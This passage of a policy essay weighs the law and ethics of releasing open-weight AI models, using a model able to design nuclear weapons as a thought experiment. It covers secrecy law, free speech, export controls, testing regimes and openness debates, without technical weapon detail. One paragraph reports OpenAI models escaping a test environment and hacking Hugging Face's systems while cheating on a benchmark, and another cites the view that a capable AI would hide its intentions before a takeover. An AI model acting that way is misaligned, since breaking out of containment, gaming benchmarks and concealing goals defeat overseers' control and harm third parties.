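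Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it can apply regardless of who produced the information or how, even to a student such as Phillips who works from public documents.

A recipe for a nuclear weapon made from ordinary materials would almost certainly be Restricted Data, because the part of the definition about weapons doesn't mention fissile material. Wentworth's garage fusion generator is a harder case, because its plans are for generating electricity and a generator running on heavy hydrogen would use no special nuclear material. The Act might therefore not cover the plans until somebody noticed that they also described most of a bomb.

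Disclosing Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or has "reason to believe" that the data will have that effect. The attorney general can also seek an injunction, a court order forbidding the act, against anyone who "is about to" break the law. For a model release, the injunction matters more than the criminal penalties because imprisoning a developer would not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

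Prosecutions under the Act are rare. Mark and Scher (2025) say in *Governing AI R&D* that one reason is that a public trial may reveal more of the secret. They give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, whom American authorities arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli agent. Some contained Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than with violating the Act.

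### The *Progressive* case

In 1979, the government used its power to seek an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used interviews and public sources to write an article for it called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland and the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, thought secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of an important debate.

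On 27 February the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine declined, and on 7 March its lawyer said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day. On 9 March Judge Warren blocked publication until he could hear the arguments in full.

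The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information. The government accepted that some of it was public, but said the article was dangerous because it explained certain concepts together for the first time. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government in a sworn statement. Warren agreed that the article contained vital ideas he couldn't find in public sources, and he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognise which facts mattered. He mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Taylor's work showed that a skilled person could learn a lot from public material that meant little to anyone else.

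Warren worried that a medium-sized country could use the article to avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would help a private individual, writing, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American one, which he took as a sign that the information was harder to obtain than the magazine claimed.

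The magazine's main defence was the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", an order that blocks publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because the Pentagon Papers described past events, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific law had forbidden their publication. He relied instead on *Near v. Minnesota*, a 1931 decision in which the Supreme Court had said that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships.

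Warren also compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously damage its rights, but people could later correct the error. If he wrongly let it publish, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This comparison is strong when the danger is likely, but Warren didn't estimate how likely annihilation was. Without an estimate, the same argument would justify suppressing almost anything that might help a country build a hydrogen bomb.

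Before ruling, Warren offered both sides mediation by a panel of five, including weapons scientists and people from the media. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement and warned that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, could raise the same conflict. The mediation offer failed, and in late March Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which would last until a full trial. It covered only the restricted technical material, which he thought the public didn't need in order to debate nuclear policy.

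The case never went to a full trial. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government gave up after other newspapers published the secret information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal of the case on 1 October, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. Higher courts therefore never decided whether the injunction was constitutional, or whether the government can treat as secret information that a private person has worked out from public sources. Another judge could disagree with the opinion.

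The government had time to act only because the magazine sent in a draft and then waited ten days, but a developer can upload a model without telling anyone. The injunction also became pointless once people outside the case published the information.

### Could a model itself be a secret?

A chatbot's correct instructions for a nuclear bomb would be a lot like Morland's article, in that they might combine public facts into an explanation that was not itself public. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance the Act would apply to such an answer. They add that the Department of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could use a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, to examine a suspect model's outputs.

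Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a developer can filter a model's answers, as with a hosted model, the outputs might be born secret but not the model itself. Open weights are a harder case because filters can't protect them. If the public could extract nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there, and publishing them would disclose those secrets to everyone.

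Zhang and Henderson also raise the possibility that only the weights holding the nuclear information would be secret. Developers usually can't identify those weights, since a model's knowledge of a subject is spread across many weights. Removable modules like those Roland and colleagues tested would make them easier to identify.

This argument fits a model that has memorised a secret better than it fits the imagined AI, which would work out the recipe only when someone asked. A physicist who can design a bomb is not Restricted Data, although her drawing of one would be. On that view, the weights are an ability, and the secret would first exist on the user's own computer, where no official could see it.

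The government could reply that if one simple question reliably produces the instructions, it makes no practical difference whether the model repeats them from its training data or calculates them. A judge who believed the danger was real would probably accept that. But the same reasoning would be hard to limit to one model, since any AI that is good enough at physics has some ability to work out weapon designs. Zhang and Henderson leave the question open, and want government evaluations to cover AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research.

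The requirement of intent might not protect a developer much. Someone who publishes a model to help medical researchers doesn't want to injure the United States, but "reason to believe" is a lower standard. Zhang and Henderson observe that the judge in the 1979 case seemed to treat that standard as met once he had found the information harmful. They also think a developer's own warnings could count against it. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to seeing real risks from its models in areas including nuclear weapons.

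That would discourage careful testing, because a company that tested its model and published the results would supply evidence against itself, while a company that never tested could say it had no reason to believe anything was wrong. Testing is also legally awkward, because a model that answered a test question correctly might create Restricted Data on the company's computers. This is one advantage of running such tests with the NNSA, as Anthropic did. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process that any developer can use, since private conversations with officials may work for only a few large companies.

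They end by doubting that controlling information is the right approach if ordinary people will soon have AI that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments might do better to intervene later in the process. That is good advice for real nuclear weapons, which need fissile material, but not for the imagined weapon.

### Are weights speech?

If publishing weights is a form of speech, an order against it would be a prior restraint, like the order against *The Progressive*. Mark and Scher expect American courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run a model, but probably not the weights. They rely on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about whether an academic needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court treated the program as speech because people use such code to exchange ideas. The appeals court did not extend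 this to object code, the form of a program that only machines read. Weights are more like object code, because they are billions of numbers that people don't use to explain ideas to each other.

The analogy isn't conclusive, because *Bernstein* doesn't bind other courts and object code for encryption doesn't answer questions in English. Critics of regulation could argue that a language model's function is expression, so a court can't separate the two. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

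Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a user produces with a model as that user's own speech. The First Amendment also protects the right to receive information, even from foreign propagandists. A ban on downloading a model would therefore affect what people can read and write, though less so if they could still use a hosted version for all harmless purposes.

Whether a restriction would be legal depends largely on its form. Mark and Scher compare classifying AI research with requiring approval before a developer releases a model. They think courts would treat classification as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An approval system could more easily survive a court challenge, because it follows set procedures and lets developers contest decisions. But they think Congress would need to pass a law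 creating it, since courts are reluctant to let agencies claim such important powers under old laws.

A ban on releasing the imagined AI would pass even the strict test. If a judge could stop an article because it might save a medium-sized country some time, another judge could surely stop a file that let anybody destroy a city. A ban on a real model would be harder to defend. An open-weight model that helped thieves who had already stolen plutonium would do harm only after several other things had gone wrong, so the government would struggle to show that the threat was direct and immediate. The First Amendment is therefore most likely to protect a release when people disagree about how dangerous the model is.

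### Export controls

Export controls restrict what people can send to other countries, including software and technical information as well as goods. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the export of some closed models' weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models whose weights anyone could download. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The Trump administration abandoned the rule a few months later.

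That exclusion reflected a general principle that American export rules mostly don't apply to published information and software. The Commerce Department can make exceptions, as it did in 2020 when it kept control of ready-to-print files for 3D-printed guns, even if someone posts them online. It could try to write a similar exception for dangerous weights, but it would face the same free-speech objections.

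The June 2026 directive against Anthropic concerned hosted models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes it as a notice that Anthropic needed a licence to export them to any foreign person. The directive could cover foreign nationals already in the United States because the rules treat giving them access to controlled technology as a "deemed export". According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and National Security Council, called it unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

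The weakest point in the government's argument against Anthropic was the claim that using a hosted model is an export. Anthropic's customers received only the model's answers, not its weights. No court ruled on this before the government lifted the controls. Sending a copy of the weights abroad is much more like an ordinary export, so the government might have a stronger legal argument against publishing a model.

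It would have to make that argument before publication. Khawam writes that export controls can still work, but only at the right "chokepoints". The clearest is the American developer that hasn't yet uploaded its model. A public website is open to foreigners, so requiring a licence for every foreign recipient would in effect forbid publication. Another chokepoint is the hardware, because the largest open-weight models need data-centre chips to run well.

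Export controls can't stop a Chinese developer such as Moonshot from publishing its weights, and according to the legal website Just Security, they do little about misuse inside the United States. A developer that checked every downloader's nationality would keep the file from honest foreigners, but an American who wanted a bomb could still download it, and a foreigner could get it through an American friend.

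### State and European AI laws

Several newer laws deal with frontier models, roughly the most capable ones at any time. New York and California are among the American states that have passed such laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. All of the newer laws can apply to models that anyone can download, but the state laws don't give anyone the power to block a model's release.

| Law | Does it name nuclear weapons? | Does it reach open-weight models? | Can it stop a release? |
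|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, above a size limit | No, it requires disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Yes, above a size limit | No, it requires disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably, since it resembles the other two | Probably | No, it requires disclosure and audits |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes, for the most capable models | Partly, through signatories' promises and the law behind the code |

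California's law, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk to include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The definition excludes information already publicly available in much the same form, so it includes a test of marginal risk. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks. The state can fine them for breaking their own framework, so a written promise to withhold a dangerous model has some legal force. A company that made no such promise can publish the model along with a description of the risk.

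The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state later removed this ban. From 1 January 2027, the amended law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act*. An incident report about a downloaded model could warn the authorities, but the developer may never learn of the incident. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

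State laws on nuclear information may also be vulnerable in court. Zhang and Henderson argued this about SB 1047, an earlier, failed California bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophes. Federal law overrides state law in fields that Congress has reserved for itself, and the Atomic Energy Act may have reserved the control of nuclear secrets. If so, states would have less power over AI that could help build nuclear weapons than over AI that could help build biological ones.

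The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it helps developers show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories agree to assess risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and to put a model on the market only if they judge its risks acceptable. The AI Act gives open-source developers some exemptions, but not for models that pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A recall would remove the file from official download pages, but private copies would remain. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, argues that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall.

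### Testing before release in the United States

The federal government now examines some models before release, but its programme seems to leave out the kind in the thought experiment. Under the voluntary programme, which President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026, agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models to cover, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. An AI that was brilliant at nuclear physics but mediocre at hacking might not be covered.

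Fortune (2026) reported in August that developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before launch. Open-weight models appeared to be excluded, and TechCentral.ie (2026), citing Axios, also reported that the review would apply only to closed models. At the time, officials were considering whether to include open models (Mitchell, 2026). An article on Tech Policy Press argues that open models should be included, because a company's decision to publish weights doesn't remove the foreseeable risks of its model. The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds, since a review before release is most valuable when the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards.

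Outsiders can't check the framework's details. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

The June order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It cites the export controls imposed on Anthropic ten days after the order and the delay of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched widely only after officials approved. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to set the rules and courts to review the decisions. It often criticizes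 the administration, though its description of the delay matches OpenAI's.

The government's testers may not be independent either. CAISI, which assessed Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department, but its staff have also been reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

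On 3 December the administration and AI companies set deadlines under a separate accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Meta and Nvidia develop open-weight models, so the audits could cover some of those, but none of the Chinese developers is on the list.

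Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each let the federal government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

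None of the three has passed. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models stay three to ten months behind hosted ones, people will be able to download models as capable as today's best hosted models well before then.

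## What is the case for releasing capable models anyway?

A government that could block a release would have to consider what people would lose. Supporters of open weights point to privacy, lower prices, independent research and better defences against attackers. Many also fear that a few companies or officials will control the best AI. These supporters usually have models like Kimi K3 in mind, and some of their arguments fail for a model that can design a bomb from ordinary materials.

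### The July letter

In July 2026 parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. According to PPC Land, the Commerce Department had earlier considered putting several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist, and the White House had considered making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked those plans, but the rise of Kimi had since weakened their position.

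On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first version had 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend. Amazon signed too, though Capital Brief reported that the head of its cloud business said parts of the letter "need further definition over time". By 3 August Microsoft's page for the letter listed more than 270 companies and organisations, not including Anthropic.

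The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without training one, and that competition between developers keeps prices down. They add that customers who run their own models control their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they think closed models have dangers too, because outsiders can't see how the models fail and a few providers become "single points of failure".

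The only attackers the letter mentions are hackers. It doesn't discuss biological or nuclear weapons, so it's unclear whether its signers would object to restrictions on a model that could help someone make one.

Money explains some of the positions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia benefits from every model that needs its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to models that only they hold, though OpenAI still signed. Nearly everyone in the dispute has something to sell, so their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

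### Independence and competition

Users can lose a hosted model overnight, as Anthropic's customers found in June, but nobody could have switched off a downloaded copy in the same way. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* cites a *Financial Times* report that the British government has since begun assessing how much losing access to the best American models would harm the country.

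Privacy is a more everyday reason. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, Iaso (2026) describes using a small local model for "incredibly boring things" such as summarising chat messages, and estimates, without giving a source, that 80 per cent of the use of self-hosted models involves private data that people don't want to risk leaking. The motive is easy to believe, even if the figure is uncertain. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the professional uses of open models.

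Most of these uses don't need a very capable model, so restricting only the most dangerous ones wouldn't affect them. It would still hurt a hospital that wanted the best available AI for patient records it can't send to anyone else. Users of the largest models also aren't fully independent, since they depend on whoever rents them a server, though they could switch providers.

Techdirt (2026) expects open-weight models to become shared infrastructure, as the free operating system Linux did, and to force the leading companies to keep improving. But hosted models also compete with one another. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Alexander recalled that people once feared Microsoft would monopolise computing, and then Apple and Google overtook it. He also expected governments to break up an AI company that grew too powerful, but that is less safe to assume when a government itself may want to control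 the AI.

### Good soon, riskier later

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) thought the benefits of openness would come sooner than its main dangers. He judged the short-term effects mostly good, since software costs almost nothing to copy and giving it away lets more people use it. He thought the medium-term effects were less clear, because a company that can't profit from its discoveries may invest less in making them. Even so, he expected that if one developer published more of its basic research, it would speed progress a little and do more good than harm.

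Bostrom considered two long-term problems. The control problem is how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. If every developer has the same algorithms, the race between them becomes closer. Suppose making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and keep its lead, but one with a month's lead will fall behind if it stops to do it, and a less careful developer may go ahead.

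Many people in the industry share this concern. Four days after the letter on open weights, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) says they are worried about intense competition combined with AI that speeds up AI research.

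A closer race also has an advantage, because it makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits. How much less depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, openness leaves influence with those who can already afford it. If ideas are scarce, it helps small groups. Bostrom illustrates this with a deliberately simple model in which building an advanced AI takes *k* key ideas and each researcher has a given idea at a rate *r* per year. A group of *n* researchers working for *y* years then succeeds with probability

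(1 − e^(−rny))^k

If *ry* is 0.1 and three ideas are needed, a lone researcher has a less than 0.1 per cent chance of finding all three, while a group of ten has a chance of about 25 per cent, nearly 300 times as high. If others have already published two of the ideas, the chances rise to about 10 and 63 per cent, and the group is less than seven times as likely to succeed. Openness would then protect the world from a large company but make it more likely that a very small group succeeded first.

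Bostrom's judgement also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of the people alive die each year, so faster progress has great value if the interests of people alive now come first and advanced AI could save many of them. If future generations count equally, avoiding a permanent catastrophe matters more than getting advanced AI a few years earlier, and he thought a closer race looked bad on that view.

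Bostrom mainly used "openness" to mean publishing code and research. Open weights are different, and Alexander worries less about them than he did about OpenAI's original plan, because people who download a model today can use it but can't easily build a better one. In 2015 he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a leading developer. He explains in a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he and other critics didn't yet know how much computing and training AI would need. Hibbard (2016) had already answered Alexander's first essay in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* by pointing to the scale of computing that human-level AI would require.

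This is a good reason to worry less about amateurs creating a superintelligence, but it doesn't stop anyone from getting weapon instructions, which only requires using the model.

### Outside research

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings, retrain it and try to break its safeguards without asking the developer's permission. Bostrom thought safety research might gain more from outsiders than other AI research. A company soon learns if it has overestimated its AI's capabilities, but it can deceive itself about safety for much longer. Outsiders may also care more about safety, since everyone benefits from it and no company can keep the profit.

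Outsiders can also use the same access to make a model more capable or more dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. A developer can instead give researchers the weights privately, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but it chooses who gets them and may leave out its harshest critics. A law guaranteeing access to independent researchers would preserve most of the benefit, though it wouldn't help a student unknown to the committee granting access.

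### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The best example for the letter's side came that same month, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse records of the attack with leading hosted models, their security safeguards blocked the requests, so it used open models on its own computers, Axios reports.

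Developers can reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But an organisation under attack needs help immediately and may not have applied for access beforehand. Open-weight models of moderate ability are therefore useful to defenders even when hosted models are better.

Techdirt describes Amodei's doubts as a repeat of an old argument about open-source software. Critics said publishing code would help attackers find flaws, but in practice people found and repaired the flaws faster. The comparison works for software mistakes but less well for a model's dangerous abilities, because an attacker doesn't want those repaired and can keep using the original file.

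Amodei's own example is biology. He worries that capable models might be able to turn pandemic viruses into weapons quickly "with widely available materials", while producing a defence takes years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. It seems to him at least as likely that attackers would gain more than defenders as the opposite, but he doesn't claim to know this and wants tests to find out. Techdirt fairly objects that he offers little evidence, though the companies behind the letter offer none about biology.

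### The danger of concentrated power

Kahn reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote in August that Amodei considers the most advanced AI too powerful to hand out widely, while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". The exchange began when the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense".

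The fear would remain even if that rumour were false, because a few organisations that owned the AI doing most of the world's work could decide what everyone else may ask it, favour themselves, or do what a government tells them. Alexander compares the alternatives to being "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", and thinks the ways of avoiding serfdom without open weights are fewer and harder.

Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. He argues that open models only partly solve this, since someone still has to pay for the computers. A company with a million chips can do far more with the same downloaded model than a person with one chip. Open weights protect people better against being denied AI altogether than against rivals who have far more of it.

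Bostrom raises the harder objection that dispersing power can itself be dangerous. If a technology makes attack much cheaper than defence, someone is more likely to use it as more independent groups acquire it. His example is an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and prohibitively expensive to guard against. In such a world, he thinks it may be easier to agree on controls if fewer groups have advanced AI at the start. But those few might behave badly, and it could also be a catastrophe if one group took control of the future for itself.

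### Is mandatory testing a ban?

Amodei replied to the letter in a post for Anthropic on 27 July, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do little for safety, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be terrorists. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, a danger that exists whether or not the public can download it.

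He proposed three measures instead. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to undergo safety testing before release. He thought testing would need to be global, and that China might agree because it too has reason to fear biological weapons.

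Critics replied that he was in effect asking for a ban. Iaso argues that mandatory testing would confine progress to big companies' laboratories. Techdirt considers safety testing important but warns that a legal requirement can turn it into a formality that only the largest firms can afford. Sacks predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval at "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei answers that Anthropic's proposals usually exempt smaller companies or less capable models. Kahn adds that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them heavily.

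The exemptions address much of the complaint about cost, but not what happens when a model fails. In a June essay quoted in BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*, Amodei compared AI models to airplanes and wrote that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". A government can reverse the release of a hosted model, but only blocking would work for open weights.

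A hosted model might also pass the test because its filters stop dangerous requests, while an equally capable open-weight model could fail the same test because examiners would have to assume that attackers will remove its filters. Amodei's proposal would therefore leave most open-weight models legal but could forbid the most capable ones, unless methods such as removable modules make their weights safer. Alexander notes that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If the test failed models with those abilities, the ban would soon cover the models that matter most to the letter's signatories.

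That may be the right result for some models, but people should be able to foresee it before they agree to the test. They can't yet, because nobody has settled what counts as failing. Amodei's July post calls for tests of hacking, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model does what people intend). His June plan also included automated AI research. Neither list includes nuclear weapons, so an AI that could explain how to build one might pass unless a biology or hacking test happened to catch it.

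### Waiting for the first disaster

Alexander thinks open weights probably can't last, but he doesn't want to campaign against them. He argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them, as it did after the September 11 attacks and the arrival of Covid-19. On this view, campaigners who demand restrictions too early use up their political influence and lose, whereas governments will need little persuasion to impose restrictions after a small disaster. He would act in advance only when waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late.

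An AI takeover is such a case, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks hacking isn't one, because criminals will do billions of dollars of damage and governments will step in long before the internet collapses.

The case is less clear for biological weapons. Alexander notes that the median number of deaths in the bioterrorist attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one. He thinks the government would then panic and ban everything. Until then, he thinks supporters of openness deserve a chance to show that good people with AI can stop bad ones.

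Alexander also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that AI may become dangerous without warning because nobody attempts an attack while it is only a little help. If, to use invented rates, there were one attempt every two years and the dangerous improvement took one year, the chance of no attempt during that year would be about 61 per cent. Alexander thinks AI will also make attempts more frequent. If they became ten times as common, the chance would fall below 1 per cent, so his reply depends heavily on attackers becoming more active early. He adds that hacking alone should alarm people enough.

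A minor attack might also teach people little. If the attacker used a downloaded model, police might not find out that AI was involved unless they recovered the computer. A ban after the attack would also apply only to later models. People would still have the model the attacker used, which is tolerable if that model only doubles the danger, but much less so if it multiplies the danger by a thousand.

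If a nuclear weapon were easy to build, there would probably be no small warning of the kind Alexander hopes for. Its first successful use could destroy a city, and by then the model that explained how to build it might be on millions of computers. Some people might fail first, and police who found a half-built device could raise the alarm. But a simple recipe would leave little time for that, so waiting for a warning would be a mistake by Alexander's own test.

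Disasters caused by hacking might also serve as a warning and lead governments to restrict open weights before any model could design such a bomb. A hosted model would probably gain the ability first, and its developer might discover this by testing for it. That would give the world a few months' notice without an explosion, though governments would have to act before others published an equally capable model.

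### Ngo and Russell

The AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly favours openness by default, because open-source software has driven progress for decades and open models have helped researchers understand how AI works. But he expects attack to outpace defence in the long run, because human bodies remain about as vulnerable as before, even though people can strengthen computer networks. He thinks it is easy to worry too much about terrorists, and is more concerned that a state such as North Korea could become able to kill billions.

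Ngo wanted open models to stay a year or two behind the best ones, as he thought they already did when he wrote. If they caught up, he would require a fixed delay before publication, during which defenders could use the model. Security researchers similarly give a company time to repair a flaw before announcing it. The delay's length is fixed to stop officials and lobbyists from extending it forever. Open models are now only months behind, which strengthens his case for a mandatory delay. A delay would help most against hacking, because software makers can use the time to repair flaws.

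Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is more alarmed. In November 2026 he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year open-weight models could pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). His concern was that users could remove a model's safeguards and make biological weapons. Current evidence doesn't show that beginners could do that, but models have improved quickly enough that this could change within a year.

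Because nobody can contain software once it has spread, Russell suggested building chips with a security lock that owners can't remove. This would address the main weakness of publication rules, that they don't affect copies people already have. But the lock would have to recognise dangerous models, including altered ones, and the chips already in use don't have it. Whoever controlled the lock would also have power over everyone's private computing, so people who support open weights because they value independence would probably like it even less than a ban.

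### If the model could design the bomb

Independence, privacy, competition and research are good reasons to publish the weights of models like today's, and they can outweigh a small added risk. These reasons would still apply to a model that could design a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. A hospital, for example, would still want to keep its records private. But none of these benefits is worth the repeated destruction of cities, and people could get most of them from a weaker open model. Scientists could provide some of the others, such as new medicines, by using the dangerous model under supervision.

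The argument that release helps defenders fails almost completely here, because software updates can't protect a city from a nuclear explosion. The argument that one more release adds little risk, because others will publish anyway, holds only after someone else has released such a model.

The concern about concentrated power still applies, and it grows as the AI becomes more capable. A company or government that alone held such an AI would have a secret route to nuclear weapons and to whatever else the AI could invent, and might use them to dominate everyone else. Publishing the weights would end that monopoly, but it would give the same power to anyone with a computer, including murderers. People who fear a monopoly would therefore need some other way to restrain its owner.

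In 2015, Alexander made a related comparison to the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he wrote, it mostly failed to press its advantage before the Soviet Union stole the plans. If someone who feared that monopoly had sent every library instructions for unstable superbombs, people might not have survived. One four-year monopoly is weak evidence that the owner of an AI monopoly would show the same restraint, especially if it could keep improving the AI. Still, people can oppose, break up or outlast a monopoly, but they would have no comparable way to take back released weights.

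## When is a capability too dangerous to distribute, and who should decide?

Publishing every model would sooner or later give everyone a catastrophic ability, while publishing none would sacrifice privacy, competition and a good deal of research. Someone therefore has to weigh each release. A simple rule is to publish the weights if

yearly benefit > extra catastrophes expected per year × cost of each catastrophe

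The rule counts only the benefits and harms that open weights add beyond those of a hosted version of the same model. It leaves out research that scientists could do just as well with the hosted version, and attacks that the hosted version would also make possible.

The table applies the rule to an ordinary capable model and to the bomb-designing AI. The figures are invented, and each death counts as a loss of $10 million.

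| | Ordinary model | Bomb-designing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | $5 billion | $500 billion |
| Extra catastrophes expected per year | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Deaths per catastrophe | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Cost per catastrophe | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected cost per year | $100 million | $10 trillion |
| Result | Publish: the benefit is 50 times the cost | Withhold: the cost is 20 times the benefit |

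For the ordinary model, the decision to release the weights depends almost entirely on the chance of a catastrophe. If it were above 1 in 2,000 a year instead of 1 in 100,000, the developer should withhold the weights, but no existing test can reliably tell those two figures apart. Part of the difficulty, according to *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), is that analysts can't assign a probability to a disaster nobody has imagined, and people tend to infer future risks only from past ones. The paper proposes inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically, which should leave fewer disasters unimagined but can't show that none remain.

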